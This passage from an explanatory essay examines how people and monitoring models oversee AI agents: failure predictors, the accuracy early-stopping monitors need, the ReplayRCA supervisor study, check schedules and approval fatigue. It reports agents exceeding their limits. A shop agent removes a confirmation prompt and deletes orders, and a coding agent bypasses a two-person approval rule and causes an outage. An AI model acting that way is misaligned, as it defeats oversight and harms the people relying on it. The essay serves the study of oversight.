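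Suppose an agent attempts 50 easy tasks and 50 hard ones, and solves 90% of the easy tasks and 10% of the hard ones. It fails five easy tasks and 45 hard ones. If its success rates stay the same on a second attempt, retrying would fix 90% of the easy failures but only 10% of the hard ones. A predictor that has learned only to recognise hard tasks would therefore flag failures that a retry seldom fixes, and would miss the failures on easy tasks, where a retry usually works.

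Existing predictors may only be detecting the task's difficulty and which model is running. Shi and Assunção studied 3,492 coding runs by seven models and found that predictors based on the agent's steps added nothing measurable to those two facts. They also note that restarting runs when FailFast raised an alarm increased success by only 0.2 points. Retrying could still help, because in repeated runs by two older Llama models, 42% of the variation in outcomes came from differences between attempts by the same model at the same task.

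### The accuracy needed to save computation

Stopping a run early can also save money, and Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues calculated how accurate a monitor must be for that to happen. They replayed recorded coding runs under a fixed budget of tokens, the small pieces of text by which providers charge for language models. In the main test, a simulated monitor could stop each run after five turns, and stopping a run left more of the budget for other attempts. They counted how many of 250 tasks the agent solved before the budget ran out.

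Adding the monitor to a good method of choosing tasks helped only once the monitor's within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 with a budget of ten million tokens, or 0.93 with five million. Assuming its scores are equally spread for failed and successful runs, a monitor that wrongly flags 10% of successful runs would have to catch about 79% of failures to reach 0.93. If the monitor made most of its errors on hard tasks, the required AUROC rose to between 0.90 and 1. With runs by the stronger Qwen3-Coder model, even a perfect monitor did not help until the budget reached 25 million tokens.

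The requirement is strict because B is small. Stopping a failing run saves only its remaining tokens, while stopping a run that would have succeeded loses a solution. Choosing the right tasks matters more. In another set of runs, concentrating on tasks the agent was likely to solve with few tokens produced 162 solutions from two million tokens, compared with 53 from taking the tasks in turn.

The replay counted a failed run only as an unsolved task, so these thresholds don't apply to preventing harm. A run that deleted a customer database would have counted the same as one that produced a useless repair. When B is nine times C, an overseer with an AUROC of 0.70 who flagged 20% of successful runs would gain about 23C per 100 runs, even though the same forecasts would be too weak to save computation in the replay. Weak forecasts still add little when a mistake would be disastrous, because having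 the agent ask before every dangerous action is safer than relying on them.

### Explaining a failure and preventing one

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tests whether language models that are good at working out why a run failed are also good at supervising the next one. The agents under supervision, also language models, did office work for a simulated online shop, such as paying refunds and correcting stock records. The simulation can return to its exact state before any step. The researchers replaced the agent's action at one step, then let the same agent continue from there by itself five times.

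Some of these continuations would have succeeded anyway, because the agent may choose differently the second time. The researchers therefore add a placebo: they restore the same state, repeat the agent's original action and again let it continue five times. The score is

repair = success rate after the new action − success rate after the original action.

In one run, the agent was about to send a customer an incomplete email at step 43. Seven of the models each wrote a better email, and the agent then succeeded in all five continuations, compared with one of five after the original. Their repair score was therefore 80 points. Another model instead changed a refund at step 42. The agent succeeded in none of the continuations after that change, compared with three of five after the original action, so the model's score was −60.

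In the diagnosis test, a model read a complete run that it knew had failed and could replace any action. In the live test, a supervisor followed the run and saw each irreversible action just before the agent took it. The supervisor could replace one such action per run. The 62 failing runs were mixed with 25 that were going to succeed, and the supervisor didn't know which were which.

| Supervisor | Repair when diagnosing a finished run | Repair when supervising live | Interventions on the 25 successful runs |
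|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 47.1 | 45.5 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Not tested | 43.5 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32.3 | 35.5 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 37.1 | 32.9 | 8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 45.2 | 30.6 | 3 |

GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best of 13 models at diagnosis but had the lowest live score of the five supervisors. Its two scores differ by 14.5 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002). The differences for the other three models could be due to chance.

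GPT-6.1 Sol intervened in all 62 failing runs, so missed failures don't explain why it fell behind. In 81% of those interventions, it made the agent read something, such as a document or an order, compared with 41% to 48% for the other supervisors. In 40% of the runs, it intervened before the step it blamed when diagnosing the same run. The agent still had to make the crucial decision later and could repeat its mistake, so intervening earlier helps only if the correction lasts until that decision. In the shop's run, making the agent reread the settings at step 3 would probably have changed nothing, because the settings contained only the misleading name.

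Canale and Soulis subtract five points for each intervention to account for the interruption. Since GPT-6.1 Sol's interventions gained 30.6 points on failing runs and had no effect on successful ones, they would be worthwhile whenever the chance of failure exceeded 5/30.6, or 16%. This threshold is much lower than the 82% in the household tasks because replacing an action here rarely ruined a good run.

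All the supervisors were models, so the experiment doesn't show whether people have the same gap between diagnosis and prevention. If they do, learners who can explain where a recorded run went wrong would also need practice at choosing what to do while a run is in progress. The experiment also doesn't test whether a supervisor can tell which attempt at a task will fail, because the failing runs came from tasks that the agent had failed in at least two of three attempts, and most of the successful runs came from a stronger agent.

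### When people step in

*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* followed 20 people through 400 tasks that they shared with a web agent. Some people hardly ever stepped in. Others let the agent work until late in the task and then finished it themselves. A third group intervened often and passed control back and forth, while a fourth stepped in earlier and only when necessary, then returned control. These groupings don't show which habit prevented the most failures.

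*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* trained models to predict when a user would step in, so that the agent could ask at that moment. Users rated agents with this ability 36.8% more useful. But the models learned from what users did, so if people usually overlook a certain kind of mistake, the agent will learn not to ask about it.

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, calculated when a check would save the most time. They weighed the time each check takes against the time needed to find an error, correct it and redo the work that followed. In their shopping task, the agent took eight steps and had an 87.5% chance of getting each one right, so it would complete all eight correctly only 34% of the time (0.875⁸). If step 1 is wrong and the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo all eight steps at 20 seconds each. A check after step 4 would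 leave only four to redo and save 80 seconds.

In a test with 48 people, scheduled checks reduced the average time per task by 13.5%, from 265 seconds with one check at the end to 229 seconds. They cut the time by about 29% when the error came early and by 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when it came late. Thirty-nine of the 48 participants preferred the scheduled checks.

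This schedule requires only an estimate of how often each step goes wrong, not a forecast about the particular run. But it considers only lost time and assumes that the agent can redo its work. The schedule that saves the most time might put the shop's first check after the deletion. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future systems could add compulsory checks before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent seems.

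### Long watches and rare failures

Before designing their schedule, Zhou and colleagues watched eight people use existing agents. Six said they were unsure when to check the agent, even though they could take control at any time. To catch a mistake as it happened, they had to keep watching, which defeated much of the purpose of using an agent.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing an AI agent gradually makes people worse at it. Users who have to approve one action after another stop paying close attention, which is known as approval fatigue. People who hand over a task also lose practice at doing it, so they are less able to recognise a mistake or take over. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, because operators become less prepared for a system's rare failures as the system becomes more capable.

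A fatal crash shows how far a driver's attention can lapse. According to Wang and colleagues, a Tesla driver who had used Autopilot regularly for months had it on for 37 minutes of his last journey. His hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time, despite seven visual and six audible warnings. The car then drove under a lorry crossing the road.

The same study examined 695 reported incidents involving AI systems. In 60 of them, the failure was visible but nobody had a real chance to stop it, and 54 of those 60 involved highly autonomous systems. The counts include only cases that reached public databases, so they can't show how often such failures happen. Neither this study nor the paper by Mitchell and colleagues measures how quickly people's attention declines while watching an agent.

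When failures are rare, as crimes on camera are, most of an overseer's warnings would be false, even if the overseer never tired. If one run in 1,000 fails, acting on the alarms of the overseer in the 100-run example would be worthwhile only if B were more than about 285 times C. Someone who read 20 runs each working day would see a failure about once every ten weeks, so they would have little opportunity to learn from feedback.

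When failures become rarer and p falls, the rule for stepping in requires stronger evidence, so even an attentive overseer will raise fewer alarms and miss a larger share of the failures. Fatigue would also increase misses, but by lowering d′. If it halved the overseer's hit rate in the 100-run example without changing the number of false alarms, the alarms would be worthwhile only when B was more than 5.1 times C, compared with 2.6 times before.

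### Choosing which moments to check

Mitchell and colleagues conclude that agents should ask for people's attention at selected moments. An agent could work freely within set limits, present related changes together for review and wait for explicit approval before a consequential action. In the shop's run, requiring approval would have stopped the agent at step 8 and shown the owner that it was about to delete 212 orders from "orders_copy". The owner would have needed to recognise the database, but not to predict the failure from the agent's first steps.

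Stepping in is more worthwhile at a gate, where B is large because the harm hasn't happened yet and C is small because the agent is already waiting. But Wang and colleagues found cases in which approval steps were missing or ineffective. A finance company's agent exported 45,000 customer records without an approval step. At Amazon, a coding agent inherited an engineer's access rights, bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems, and took a service offline for about 13 hours. To be useful, a gate also has to be somewhere the agent can't change it, since the shop's agent removed a confirmation prompt at step 7.

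Too many gates can also bring back approval fatigue. The runs in *ReplayRCA* had an average of 17 irreversible actions each, so someone responsible for 20 such runs a day would face 340 decisions. A model could check every action and pass only the doubtful ones to a person. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small model, intervened in all 62 failing runs and three of the 25 successful ones. At those rates, a person overseeing 100 runs with ten failures would review about 21, nearly half of them real failures. That figure is optimistic, because the agents in the experiment failed those tasks consistently.

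Mitchell and colleagues argue that people may not adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine gives them results to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan already under way. Better explanations might make those decisions easier, but tired people may not read them, and the explanations can be wrong. The authors therefore also recommend breaks, shifts and regular practice at doing the work without AI. They base these proposals largely on research into other kinds of automation and report no experiment of their own with people overseeing agents.

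An employer could check whether such measures work by planting known errors in agents' runs and counting how many an overseer catches. Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving an overseer who misses one a break, a different task or retraining. The employer should also count false alarms, because overseers who expect planted errors may object more often without getting better at spotting errors. If planted errors are frequent, overseers would also come to think failures are more common than they are, much as the handball goalkeepers learned a thrower's habit that later misled them.
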